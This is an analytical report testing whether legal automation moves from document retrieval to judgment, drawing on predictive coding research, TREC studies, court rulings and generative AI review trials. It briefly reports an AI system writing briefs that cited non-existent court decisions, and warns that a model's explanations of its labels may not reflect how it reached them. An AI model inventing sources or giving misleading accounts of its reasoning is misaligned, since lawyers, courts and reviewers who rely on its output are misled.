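# Forecasting the order in which professional judgment tasks are automated: the evidence from law

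## The claim that automation moves from finding information to making decisions

Lawyers, doctors and accountants find and sort information, write, advise and make decisions. Many forecasts assume that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over these tasks in a fixed order, starting with finding information, moving on to sorting and drafting, and reaching judgment and discretion last, if at all. This report calls that assumption the retrieval-first claim. People who hold it expect a long interval between AI that finds documents for a court or government office and AI that makes the decisions there. A recent example is *Metis AI* (2026), which describes law as a "sharp gradient", with document processing, which AI now largely handles, at one end and judicial reasoning at the other.

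The claim predicts the order in which tasks will be automated, so the dates when that happens can refute it. The clearest evidence against it would be machines matching lawyers on a task of contested judgment while people still had to find the relevant documents themselves. The claim would also be weaker if machines became good at searching, drafting and deciding within a couple of years of each other, because even if the order held, it would give forecasters almost no warning. Some people, though, make the claim impossible to refute by calling a task routine as soon as a machine does it, a habit that began in labour economics.

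### Routine tasks and the lawyers

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why workplaces that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They split jobs into tasks and called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They described the remaining tasks with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." On this view, a skilled driver cannot write down how she drives, so nobody can program a machine to copy her.

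Their model is short enough to give. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is nonroutine labour. Computers and routine workers simply add up, so one replaces the other. Their sum multiplies nonroutine labour, so more computing makes an hour of nonroutine work more valuable. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, the pay for routine work falls with the price of the machine, and demand for nonroutine work rises. In US data from 1960 to 1998 the economists found this shift within industries, occupations and education groups, and they estimated that it explains 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

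The paper lists legal writing with medical diagnosis as nonroutine work that computers would support but not replace, and it treats better bibliographic searches as a cheap input that improves legal research. This is close to the retrieval-first claim, but Autor and his co-authors separated tasks with known rules from tasks without them, and a decision can have known rules. Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, helped to build a system in 1988 that made such a decision. According to Susskind and Susskind (2018) in *The Future of the Professions*, it told users whether a 1986 British statute on latent damage applied to them and whether they had run out of time to sue. Users got a legal conclusion without consulting the Oxford expert whose knowledge the program contained. This is hard to reconcile with a strict retrieval-first forecast, but it is consistent with a forecast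 that routine tasks are automated first.

Predictions about lawyers then blurred the two lines. Susskind's earlier books describe legal work moving from bespoke service towards a commodity. According to a Jotwell review of *The End of Lawyers?*, only a shrinking group of "expert trusted advisers" goes on handcrafting solutions. In March 2011 the *New York Times* published John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Passages quoted in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) compare two cases. In 1978 television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents for an antitrust lawsuit, and in January 2011 a Californian firm helped to analyse 1.5 million for less than $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7, without adjusting for inflation. The article also included an estimate that one lawyer would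 be enough where 500 had once been needed, which Recht's *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (2011) reproduces.

That last number is about jobs rather than tasks. The economist James Bessen, quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Automating the Professions*, pointed out that the number of paralegals grew strongly while software that did part of their work became a billion-dollar business. So the number of lawyers or paralegals cannot show when any of their tasks were automated.

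The nearest thing to a timetable is *The Great Disruption* (2014), by the American law professors McGinnis and Pearce. It named five areas that machines would enter: discovery (the exchange of documents in a lawsuit), legal search, document generation, brief generation and the prediction of case outcomes. According to Jotwell's review, the article predicted that machines would replace lawyers' search function and that within ten to fifteen years (2024 to 2029) computer services would routinely write the first draft of most transactional documents. Briefs would be harder. Outcome prediction does not fit this sequence well, since the article itself cited a 2002 project in which a statistical model forecast US Supreme Court decisions better than a set of experts did. A reply on the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2014) questioned even the first step, arguing that a lawyer's success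 often depends on a flair for analogies and telling hypotheticals, which does not reduce cleanly to computation.

Meanwhile, machine learning had undermined the reason for expecting any such order, because software that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor described such software as inferring the rules that people apply tacitly. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, extended this idea to judges, arguing that if a statistical model fits a judge's past decisions, the judge was following a routine all along without noticing it. Daniel Susskind, an economist and Richard's son, objects in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) that the machine's rules need not resemble the human ones. A Stanford system matched dermatologists at recognising cancerous lesions by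 comparing a photograph with 129,450 past cases, which is not how a dermatologist works. On this view, whether a task can be automated depends on whether it is "routinisable" for a machine, and the set of such tasks grows over time.

I think most readers of the record would agree that Daniel Susskind has the stronger argument, but his own test has a similar risk. If "routinisable" just means that a machine can do the task, we can't use it to predict which task comes next. A fair test of the retrieval-first claim has to sort tasks by features that anyone can check beforehand, such as whether competent people disagree about the answer. The claim might still hold under that test for reasons unrelated to Polanyi, such as the consequences of errors or the rules about who may decide.

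### A late delivery

Suppose a drinks company buys a bottling machine for $2 million. The machine is due on 1 March but arrives four weeks late. The seller blames a dock strike. The buyer answers that the seller booked its ship too late, and that booking on time would have avoided the strike.

A commercial contract is a set of promises that courts will enforce, and many of its clauses settle in advance who bears which risk. Under one clause here, the seller owes 0.5 per cent of the price, or $40,000, for each full week of delay. A force majeure clause exempts the seller from this charge when the delay is due to events beyond its reasonable control. Lawyers read such clauses before signature to compare the draft with the terms their client will accept. They read them again years later, for instance when someone wants to buy the company and needs to know what it has promised to whom.

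If the buyer sues in a US court, it files a complaint, the seller answers, and discovery begins. Each side may demand documents that bear on the dispute. The other side must search its own files and hand over the "responsive" documents, meaning those the requesting side is entitled to receive, apart from privileged material such as confidential legal advice. Each side is therefore responsible for finding the emails that could damage its own case, so opponents fight over search methods and judges end up ruling on them. Many cases effectively end during discovery. Only 0.6 per cent of the federal civil cases that closed in 2025 did so during or after a trial, according to Financier Worldwide's *Discovery disrupted* (2026), and lawyers often blame the cost of discovery for the small number of trials.

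A judge who reaches the end of a case must decide it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that judges must do so even where the law has a gap, must justify each step so that the parties and higher courts can check it, and must apply rules on the burden of proof where the evidence is insufficient. For example, a seller relying on an excuse would normally have to prove it, so if no record shows when the seller booked its ship, the seller loses the point.

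The contract may instead send disputes to arbitration. The parties then put their case to one or more private arbitrators, whom they usually help to choose, and receive an award in place of a judgment. The arbitrators' power comes largely from the parties' consent. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards and may refuse only on narrow grounds, for example that a party had no chance to present its case or that the arbitrators went beyond the powers the parties gave them. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough, so an error in an award is much harder to undo than one in a judgment.

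### Six kinds of task

The bottling-machine dispute includes every kind of work whose order of automation the retrieval-first claim predicts. *Retrieval* is finding the documents or legal sources that meet a stated need, such as the seller's emails about shipping dates or earlier cases on strikes and late delivery. *Classification* is putting an item into one of a fixed set of categories, as when a reviewer marks each email responsive or not responsive to a request for "all documents concerning the cause of the delay".

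*Prediction* is estimating something not yet known, such as the chance that this judge will side with the buyer. In the method Remus and Levy sketch, a forecaster codes each of the judge's past cases as 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 if not, describes each case by a list of characteristics, and estimates a weight for each characteristic. The forecaster then uses the weights to predict the outcome of a new case. The method works badly if the judge is erratic or if the new case differs from the old ones, and even a perfect forecast gives no reason why the buyer ought to win. *Drafting* is producing a text for a legal purpose, such as the delay clause, the letter demanding $40,000, or the brief.

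*Judgment* is applying a standard to facts where competent people can disagree about the answer. For example, two good commercial lawyers could read the same file and disagree about whether the strike was beyond the seller's reasonable control, given that an earlier booking would have avoided it. *Discretion* is the power to choose among several outcomes that the law permits. An arbitrator who finds for the buyer might order the seller to pay all, half or none of the buyer's legal costs, and any of these orders would be within her powers. Two arbitrators can therefore split the costs differently without either making an error, whereas a judge who gets the strike question wrong has made one.

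These categories overlap, and the overlap in document review matters a great deal for the claim. Most people classify document review as finding information, but Remus and Levy define its essence as the lawyer's judgment that a document is or is not responsive. For example, an email in which a shipping clerk complains about "the usual chaos at the port" may or may not concern the cause of the delay. A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that these are small judgments, repeated thousands of times, and that a senior lawyer can settle the doubtful ones. But that reply replaces the distinction between finding and judging with one between small judgments and large ones.

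### Capability, reliance and authority

A task can be "automated" in at least three senses, each with its own date. It passes the capability threshold when a machine matches qualified people on it in a controlled test, the reliance threshold when people act on the machine's output without redoing the work, and the authority threshold when an institution makes that output binding.

In the email example, software has the capability if it sorts a test set as accurately as a team of reviewers. The seller's lawyers might still read every message because they fear what the buyer will tell the judge. They rely on the software once they hand over the messages it selected and leave the rest unread. In the strike example, a language model has the capability if it agrees with experienced judges as often as they agree with one another. An arbitrator relies on the model if she adopts its finding without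 opening the file, but the award binds the parties only because she signed it. The model's answer would have authority if the parties had agreed in their contract that its ruling was final.

The size of the task also matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that models that do well on individual legal tasks do not yet reliably complete demanding, multi-step work. A model that reads the force majeure clause correctly may still be unfit to handle the whole claim, and the client has to decide whether to rely on it for all of that work.

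The thresholds don't have to come in order, either. Parties could agree to be bound by a delay calculator that nobody had ever tested. In 2023, lawyers in a case against the airline Avianca filed AI-written briefs that cited non-existent decisions, so reliance came before capability. *Metis AI* recounts how British courts relied on faulty accounting software to convict more than 900 people who ran local post offices. The retrieval-first claim could therefore be true of capability and false of authority, or the reverse, and a test that uses a single date for each task will miss this.

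### Law as a test case

Few professions document their work as well as law does. Many US law firms bill corporate clients by task, using a standard set of 114 codes that Remus and Levy grouped into thirteen kinds of work. The codes were not designed to fit a theory of automation. Courts settle disputes over new methods in dated rulings. Attempts to apply AI to legal reasoning date back to at least the early 1970s, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), so researchers did not wait for search to be solved before trying harder tasks.

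Law can also mislead a forecaster, because lawyers hold a licensed monopoly. Susskind and Susskind describe this as part of a "grand bargain", in which society gives professions exclusive rights in return for looking after a body of expertise. A delay between software becoming capable of legal work and people relying on it may therefore reflect who is allowed to give legal advice more than what the software can do. McGinnis and Pearce thought this a weak barrier, because laws against unauthorised practice had already failed to stop online legal services. Even so, such laws restrain a company selling legal advice much more than a judge who privately consults a model.

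A monopoly over a current method also offers no protection if people stop using that method. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (2018), Richard Susskind calls the routine/non-routine distinction "outdated" and points to online courts, where the parties submit evidence and argument electronically and a human judge still decides. Such a court could resolve the bottling-machine dispute without closing speeches. The case would then involve no oral advocacy, but a list of automated tasks would miss this change because no machine had learned to do the advocacy.

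In litigation, each side also pays people to find fault with the other's automated tools. This slows reliance on the tools, but it also exposes their errors and puts them on the record. Benefits offices and hospitals have no such adversary in their daily work, so they could come to rely on automation sooner and on weaker evidence. The dates from law would then be too late as a forecast for them.

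The hardest problem is that many legal questions have no agreed answer. A test on the strike question can only compare the machine with people who disagree among themselves. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, commented under it that well-trained annotators often agree remarkably little, so it is easier than one might think to write a program that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. If the same is true of judges and arbitrators, a machine can match the experts on a contested question with a score that would be a failure in a search for an email that either exists or does not.

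## Document review with predictive coding

Document review is the usual starting point for the claim that retrieval is automated first, and it has the longest record of measurement of any legal task. By the 1980s, information scientists were testing how well lawyers find documents, and judges have ruled on the use of review software since 2012. Software caught up with lawyers early, but the tests also showed that lawyers who read the same documents often disagree about which ones to hand over, so it is less clear what kind of task the software had learned.

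### Four ways to review 100,000 documents

Suppose the buyer of the late bottling machine asks for "all documents concerning the cause of the delay", and the seller collects 100,000 emails and files. Traditionally, a senior lawyer writes guidelines on what counts as responsive, and junior or temporary lawyers read every document and code it as responsive or not and as privileged or not. A more experienced colleague rechecks part of their work. Under the US federal rules, a lawyer then certifies that the response follows a reasonable inquiry.

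Keyword search reduces the number of documents reviewers must read. The lawyers write a query such as "strike OR dock OR (ship AND late)", often after negotiating it with the other side. The computer returns every document that matches, and the reviewers read only those. They would miss a shipping clerk's email about "the usual chaos at the port" because it contains none of these words.

Predictive coding replaces the query with examples. A lawyer picks a seed set of perhaps 1,000 documents, at random or by keyword, and codes each as responsive or not. The software turns each document into a list of features. Cormack and Grossman, a computer scientist and a lawyer, tested a version in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) in which the features are just overlapping strings of four characters, each either present or absent.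 A learning algorithm gives every feature a weight, so that the responsive examples score high and the others low, and the software uses those weights to score the whole collection.

The lawyer then codes more examples to improve the weights. If she picks them or they are chosen at random, the protocol is called simple passive learning. If the software picks the documents whose scores lie closest to the dividing line, it is called simple active learning. Training ends when more examples no longer seem to help, a point the trade calls stabilisation. The software then scores every document, and reviewers read those above a cut-off and only a sample of the rest, as a check.

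Continuous active learning trains the classifier during the review itself, with no separate training stage. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a procedure in which the lawyer supplies a single responsive document, or writes one from the wording of the other side's request. The software adds 100 random documents, temporarily treats them as not responsive, trains a classifier and ranks the collection. The reviewer codes the top document. The software then draws 100 new random documents, retrains with the new label, ranks the collection again and offers a slightly larger batch. This repeats until the reviewer has found enough responsive documents. Once she marks the clerk's email as responsive, for example, other messages about trouble at the port move up the list.

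### Recall, precision, F1 and elusion

Suppose that 2,000 of the seller's 100,000 documents are responsive, and that a review selects 2,500 documents, of which 1,600 are correct. Four numbers describe the result:

- Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 1,600 / 2,000 = 80 per cent.
- Precision, the share of the selected documents that are responsive: 1,600 / 2,500 = 64 per cent.
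- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64) ≈ 71 per cent.
- Elusion, the share of the documents set aside that are in fact responsive: 400 / 97,500 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

F1 combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two. A seller who hands over all 100,000 documents has perfect recall but precision of 2 per cent, which gives an F1 of about 4 per cent.

This review missed a fifth of the responsive documents, even though its elusion was only 0.4 per cent. The figure was low because very few documents in the collection were responsive. A lawyer who set aside everything unread would have an elusion of only 2 per cent. A much worse review could also have an elusion of 0.4 per cent. If only 500 documents were responsive and the review found 100 of them among its 2,500, it would again miss 400, and its recall would be 20 per cent.

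In a real case nobody knows how many responsive documents the review missed, so lawyers estimate the number from a sample of the unread documents. A sample of 1,500 would contain about six responsive documents. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, finding six is consistent with the review having missed roughly 140 to 850, which means recall could be between about 65 and 92 per cent.

### What the lawyers thought they had found

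Experienced lawyers misjudged recall long before predictive coding. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, followed the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit as it searched just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, with an IBM keyword system. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into queries. The lawyers graded the results and could ask for more searching until they were satisfied that they had over 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

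The researchers then sampled parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant material, and gave the samples to the same lawyers without saying where they came from. On the 40 requests used for measurement, precision averaged 79 per cent and recall 20 per cent. The recall figure was a maximum, because the sampling covered only part of the unretrieved collection.

The searches failed because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers searched for "accident", but staff who might be to blame had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One engineering system appeared under at least five names, including "wire warp" and "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing it and stopped only because they ran out of time.

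Adding words to a query to shorten the list of hits further reduces the share of relevant documents it finds. Suppose a query requires five terms. The searcher has a 0.7 chance of thinking of each term, and each term has a 0.7 chance of appearing in a relevant document. If these chances are independent, the query finds 0.49⁵, or less than 3 per cent, of the relevant documents.

Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic search, objected that the searchers could have found more with broader queries or by ranking the results, though they would also have retrieved more irrelevant documents. That is a fair defence of the software, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers stopped searching. They could see that most of the documents they retrieved were useful, but had no way to see what they had missed.

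### Reviewers against software at TREC

Reading every document would avoid the problem of missing words, so lawyers long treated it as the standard for other methods to meet. But readers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Ellen Voorhees, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared the relevance judgments of three professional assessors on 49 topics. She measured overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 42 to 49 per cent. Voorhees concluded that 65 per cent recall at 65 per cent precision was a practical ceiling for any search system, because people agree with one another only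 to that extent.

Lawyers were no more consistent in judging which documents were relevant. In 2010 Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two professional teams re-review 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked 28 per cent. Each team's overlap with the original production, measured the same way, was about 16 per cent. Grossman and Cormack calculated that one team's F1 score was 68 per cent with a senior lawyer's rulings as the answer key, and 28 per cent with the original production as the key.

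NIST also runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams test search methods on shared collections. Its Legal Track began in 2006, and Baron, one of its founders, traced it to his experience of a massive search through White House emails. The 2009 exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, with a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer, the "topic authority", advised the teams and wrote guidelines. Law students or professional reviewers then coded a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal any coding to the topic authority, who made the final decision, and the resulting codings served as the answer key.

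Grossman and Cormack graded the human reviewers against the same answer key and estimated how they would have done on the whole collection. They compared the reviewers with two teams, the search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo.

| Request | Recall, assisted / manual | Precision, assisted / manual | F1, assisted / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% | 84% / 10% |
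| Accounting-rule transactions | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% | 76% / 40% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% | 77% / 17% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% | 80% / 30% |
| Football and gambling | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% | 83% / 84% |
| Average | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% | 80% / 36% |

The differences in average precision and F1 were far too large to be due to chance, while the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The assisted teams read on average 1.9 per cent of the documents. H5 handled the destruction request with a large set of precise queries and no machine learning, so only four of the five results concern predictive coding. In those four, a person also read every document the team produced, which took Waterloo 118 hours in total. The experiment therefore compared a few people using software with many people reading documents. By that comparison,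 TAR reached the capability threshold in 2009.

### Objections to the answer key

Critics objected to almost every part of this design. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, list the main complaints: the reviewers were unskilled or badly supervised, they understood relevance differently from the topic authority, the teams used extraordinary skill or effort, the appeals biased the answer key in the teams' favor, and the topic authority was biased and did not judge blind.

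The complaint about appeals is the most serious. A team had no reason to appeal against a coding that agreed with its own, even if both were wrong. On four requests, the best entries' estimated recall rose from less than 20 per cent before the appeals to about 80 per cent afterwards. The researchers also had ties to the two teams they studied. Cormack had helped to build the Waterloo system, and Grossman was the topic authority for the one request that H5 took on. They had picked the two teams from eleven knowing that these had scored best, but the result held after they corrected the statistics for this.

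They have a good explanation for the jump in recall. When responsive documents are rare, even careful reviewers add many irrelevant ones to the answer key. In the 100,000-document example, a reviewer who miscodes just 2 per cent of the 98,000 irrelevant documents adds 1,960 of them to the key, nearly as many as the 2,000 responsive ones. A good search won't find those 1,960, so its recall looks much too low until someone removes them.

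In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) reread a sample of documents whose codings the topic authorities had overturned on appeal, to check whether those decisions were right. They judged the topic authority clearly right in nearly 90 per cent of cases and clearly wrong in about 5 per cent, and found the coding arguable in about 5 per cent.

In 2017 they avoided the appeals by simulating reviews of an older TREC collection, using relevance judgments that NIST's assessors had made decades before. Software suggested documents, one assessor checked them, and a second settled disagreements. This method reached 64 per cent recall and 82 per cent precision, compared with 57 and 69 per cent for an assessor reading all 567,528 documents, and required about 4 per cent as much reading.

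They also used 401,960 emails from the office of a governor of Virginia, which the state archivist Roger Christman had already sorted by hand. The software's recall was about the same as his and its precision was slightly better. The amount of reading it saved depended on the question. More than a third of the emails he had to sort into records and non-records were records, and for that task the software saved only about 13 per cent of the reading.

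The objection that predictive coding requires extraordinary skill has also weakened. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports a later TREC exercise in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 at the point where recall equals precision, while two human-assisted efforts scored 0.67 and 0.51. Lawyers who still preferred people argued in 2020 that manual checks after predictive coding improve precision. Grossman and Cormack (2021) agreed but replied that the checks lower recall. These replies all come from researchers defending their own result, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another of their experiments.

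### The tools that vendors sold

Many vendors cited the 2011 result in support of products that worked differently from Waterloo's system, which was an early form of continuous active learning. In 2014 Cormack and Grossman compared the protocols on eight tasks, four from TREC and four from real legal matters, using a simulated reviewer who made mistakes. They counted the documents a person would have to read to reach 75 per cent recall.

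Continuous active learning needed between 4,000 and 18,000 documents. Simple passive learning, then in wide commercial use, needed between 7,000 and 99,000, even with the best training set size. Simple active learning came close to the continuous version, but only if the lawyer stopped training at exactly the right moment, which she could not know in advance.

A random seed set was risky when responsive documents were rare. For the request about financial forecasts, 1,000 random documents contained two responsive ones, and even continuous active learning then needed 637,000 documents to reach the target. When the seed set came from a short keyword search instead, it needed 6,000. A lawyer who bought "predictive coding" around 2012 may therefore have bought something much weaker than the system that had outperformed the reviewers.

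### Approval by the courts, 2012 to 2016

US judges accepted predictive coding before this comparison was made. In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis*, a sex-discrimination suit against an advertising group. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, collects passages in which he cited their 2011 article and asked for higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, in March 2015, he treated it as settled that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review if it wanted to, and noted that the choice of seed set matters much less with continuous active learning.

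Courts abroad relied on the same evidence. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court accepted that predictive coding was at least as accurate as manual review, and the judge cited the TREC averages of 59.3 per cent recall for people and 76.7 per cent for TAR. Master Matthews quoted that passage in February 2016 when he approved predictive coding in the English case *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, and a court in the Australian state of Victoria quoted the Irish judgment that December. Judges in four countries therefore relied on one experiment with five requests, which is less evidence than the number of rulings suggests, although the experiment's conclusion has held up.

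Courts permitted TAR but did not require it. In *Hyles v. New York City*, in August 2016, the plaintiff wanted Peck to make the city use TAR instead of keywords. Peck thought TAR was the better method but refused, because the party producing the documents may choose how to search for them. These rulings let lawyers rely on the software, but none gave its output binding force. A lawyer still had to sign for the production, and the other side could still argue that documents were missing.

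### How many lawyers used it

Lawyers were slow to adopt predictive coding once it was permitted. The American Bar Association's annual technology survey showed more use of it in 2012, according to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Trends*. But in the 2022 survey, 73 per cent of respondents were completely unfamiliar with it, the software vendor Nextpoint (2023) reported. The American Bar Association described document review tools that year as spreading "slowly but surely".

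Among the few respondents who had used predictive coding, 89.3 per cent had used it to prioritise documents, according to the JD Supra copy of Nextpoint's article. A firm that starts with the documents most likely to be relevant but still reads the rest has not crossed the reliance threshold.

These percentages are shares of lawyers, and lawyers with small cases have little use for a classifier. The share of documents that went through predictive coding was probably much higher, since the largest cases and investigations have the most to gain from it. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which demands huge document productions when companies merge, has approved predictive coding workflows and occasionally rejected them, according to a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Legal Tech’s Predictions for E-discovery in 2026* (2026). Specialists have since turned to newer tools. Of the 559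 people eDiscovery Today (2026) surveyed, 66.2 per cent reported using generative AI for document review. That figure isn't comparable with the bar association's, because a trade publication on e-discovery mostly reaches people who already work with such software.

### Retrieval or judgment

This history supports the retrieval-first claim only if the reviewers were finding facts, and Grossman and Cormack (2012) make the best case that they were. They asked eleven well-known e-discovery lawyers, judges and academics to pick out, by eye, which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. The eleven gave nine different answers, although a ruler would have settled every case. So disagreement among reviewers doesn't prove that a question has no right answer. Only about 5 per cent of the overturned codings at TREC were arguable, so Grossman and Cormack attributed most disagreement to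 human error.

At TREC, however, reviewers were measured against one person's judgment, that of the topic authority. The 5 per cent is the share that remained arguable after a senior lawyer had written guidelines. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack had sorted, without such guidelines, 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers missed on two of the requests, and about a third of those misses were open to reasonable disagreement. The reviewer was plainly wrong in 65 per cent, and the answer was debatable in 4 per cent. In the other 31 per cent the reviewer's reading was reasonable but differed from the topic authority's. For example, the topic authority counted an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full and the user should delete some items as a document about the destruction of documents. Another good lawyer might not have.

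Individual reviewers are also inconsistent. Grossman, as topic authority, reconsidered ten of her own contested rulings without seeing her original decisions. She confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. Christman, the Virginia archivist, recoded a sample of his emails two years later, and his two sets of codes overlapped by 60 to 81 per cent, depending on the question. That is more than two different reviewers usually reach, but he was applying his own standard to emails he had already read.

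Document review involved judgment from the start, so it is poor evidence that machines master finding before judging. Predictive coding took on both at once, because it was trained on labels that reflected a lawyer's view of what counted. The software did not set that standard, and the seller's lawyer still has to decide whether the shipping clerk's email meets it. After she has coded a few like it, the software can apply her answer to the other 99,000 or so documents.

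## Document review by generative AI

A lawyer has to train predictive coding software by labelling documents. Generative AI tools, which run on large language models, can instead work from the review protocol, the written guidelines she would give a human reviewer. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang et al., 2024) was the first study to test this in a live legal matter, using GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models reached 96 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision without any tuning to the matter.

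### From labelled examples to written instructions

In the bottling-machine case, the lawyer might write that a document is responsive if it helps to explain why the machine left port late, but not if it merely mentions the delivery date. She would add people's names and nicknames and any unusual trade terms. A tool such as aiR for Review, sold by the software company Relativity, sends these instructions and the text of one document to a language model. The model returns a score from 0 (junk) to 4 (highly relevant), a short explanation and quotations from the document. It could mark the clerk's email about "the usual chaos at the port" as relevant even if nobody had labelled a similar message.

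The model judges each document separately, without learning from earlier ones, according to Relativity's *aiR for Review*. If the lawyer disagrees with a label, she must reword the instructions and rerun them. A reviewer's mistake on one document therefore doesn't spread to others, but a badly worded instruction affects all of them. The lawyer also doesn't need a stock of responsive examples to start with, a requirement that was a serious problem for predictive coding when responsive documents were rare.

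A language model can also explain its label in prose that reads like an argument, whereas a classifier's score is a sum of thousands of small weights that no lawyer could read as one. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) warns that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its label and may make reviewers trust the label too much. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, so they had no commercial reason to raise the problem. Software can check that a quoted passage appears in the document, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the conclusion.

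### A second review of a closed matter

Redgrave, an American law firm that specialises in electronic discovery, tested aiR on a finished case in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The team turned the original review guidelines into instructions for the tool and tried them on 50 documents at a time. In the first batch, the tool's decisions differed from the original reviewers' on six documents, and the lawyers who had managed the review agreed with the tool on five. In the second batch, the decisions differed on ten, and the lawyers agreed with the tool on four. After each batch the team reworded the instructions, because the tool was marking documents responsive merely for containing certain industry terms.

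The two managing lawyers then each recoded half of a sample of 1,600 documents and found 559 responsive in total. The tool had selected 554, of which 469 were correct, so its recall was 83.9 per cent and its precision 84.7 per cent. Of the 90 responsive documents it missed, it had scored 69 as borderline, 10 as not relevant and 2 as junk, and had failed to process 9. Counting the borderline documents as selected raises recall to 96.2 per cent and lowers precision to 58.4 per cent.

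The counts in the published article give a recall of 83.9 per cent, which is the figure to use instead of the 89 per cent in an excerpt released before publication. Even 83.9 per cent may be slightly too high. The researchers had already removed about 6 per cent of the documents because they contained no text, too little or too much. They told the two lawyers not to defer to the tool's predictions, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding them, and only one lawyer judged each document. However, the tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so the result was about two years behind the technology when it was published.

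The researchers also had the tool sort the documents by issue, and it did badly on some issues that a clerk would find easy. One issue covered only documents from 2023. The tool had no access to the date fields, so it marked 93 documents where the reviewers had marked 27, and only 15 were in both sets. On another issue, where most of the evidence was in spreadsheets and charts, it marked 23 documents and the reviewers marked 57. The tool was better at work that required interpretation than at picking out documents by date, which an ordinary database filter can do, but this was because it was designed to work only from extracted text.

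### The Redgrave study

Redgrave's second test, published in June 2026 as the working paper *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, used a harder question. It covered 45,004 documents from the public archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document counted as responsive only if it was evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded the US rules on marketing medicines and handling controlled substances. An email about opioid sales did not count unless it was also evidence of such conduct. Good lawyers disagree about what counts as reckless disregard, so the reviewers had to exercise judgment, in the sense used here, on thousands of documents.

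One of Redgrave's lawyers ran aiR on the collection. Separately, a team of 24 reviewers worked through it with active learning, a form of predictive coding. The review company that supplied the team did not tell its members that they were part of a study, as Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) explains. An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. His codings served as the answer key. Robert Keeling, in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, gives the main results:

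| | aiR for Review | 24 reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyer or reviewer time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the recall figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 78 to 93 per cent for the tool and from about 53 to 74 per cent for the team. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers also counted close calls against the tool.

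An estimated 3,300 documents in the whole collection were responsive. The tool missed about 400 of them and the team about 1,200. But the tool selected about 10,000 documents, nearly twice as many as the team, and most of them were irrelevant. If lawyers read all 10,000 before handing anything over, much of the saving in hours disappears. Keeling thinks the extra reading is often worthwhile in high-stakes cases, where a missed document can do more damage than an irrelevant one.

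Precision was much lower than in the closed matter, mostly because responsive documents were rarer. They made up 35 per cent of the earlier sample and 7 per cent of this one. Even with the same error rates, the tool's precision would have fallen to about 45 per cent. The harder legal test probably accounts for the rest of the drop.

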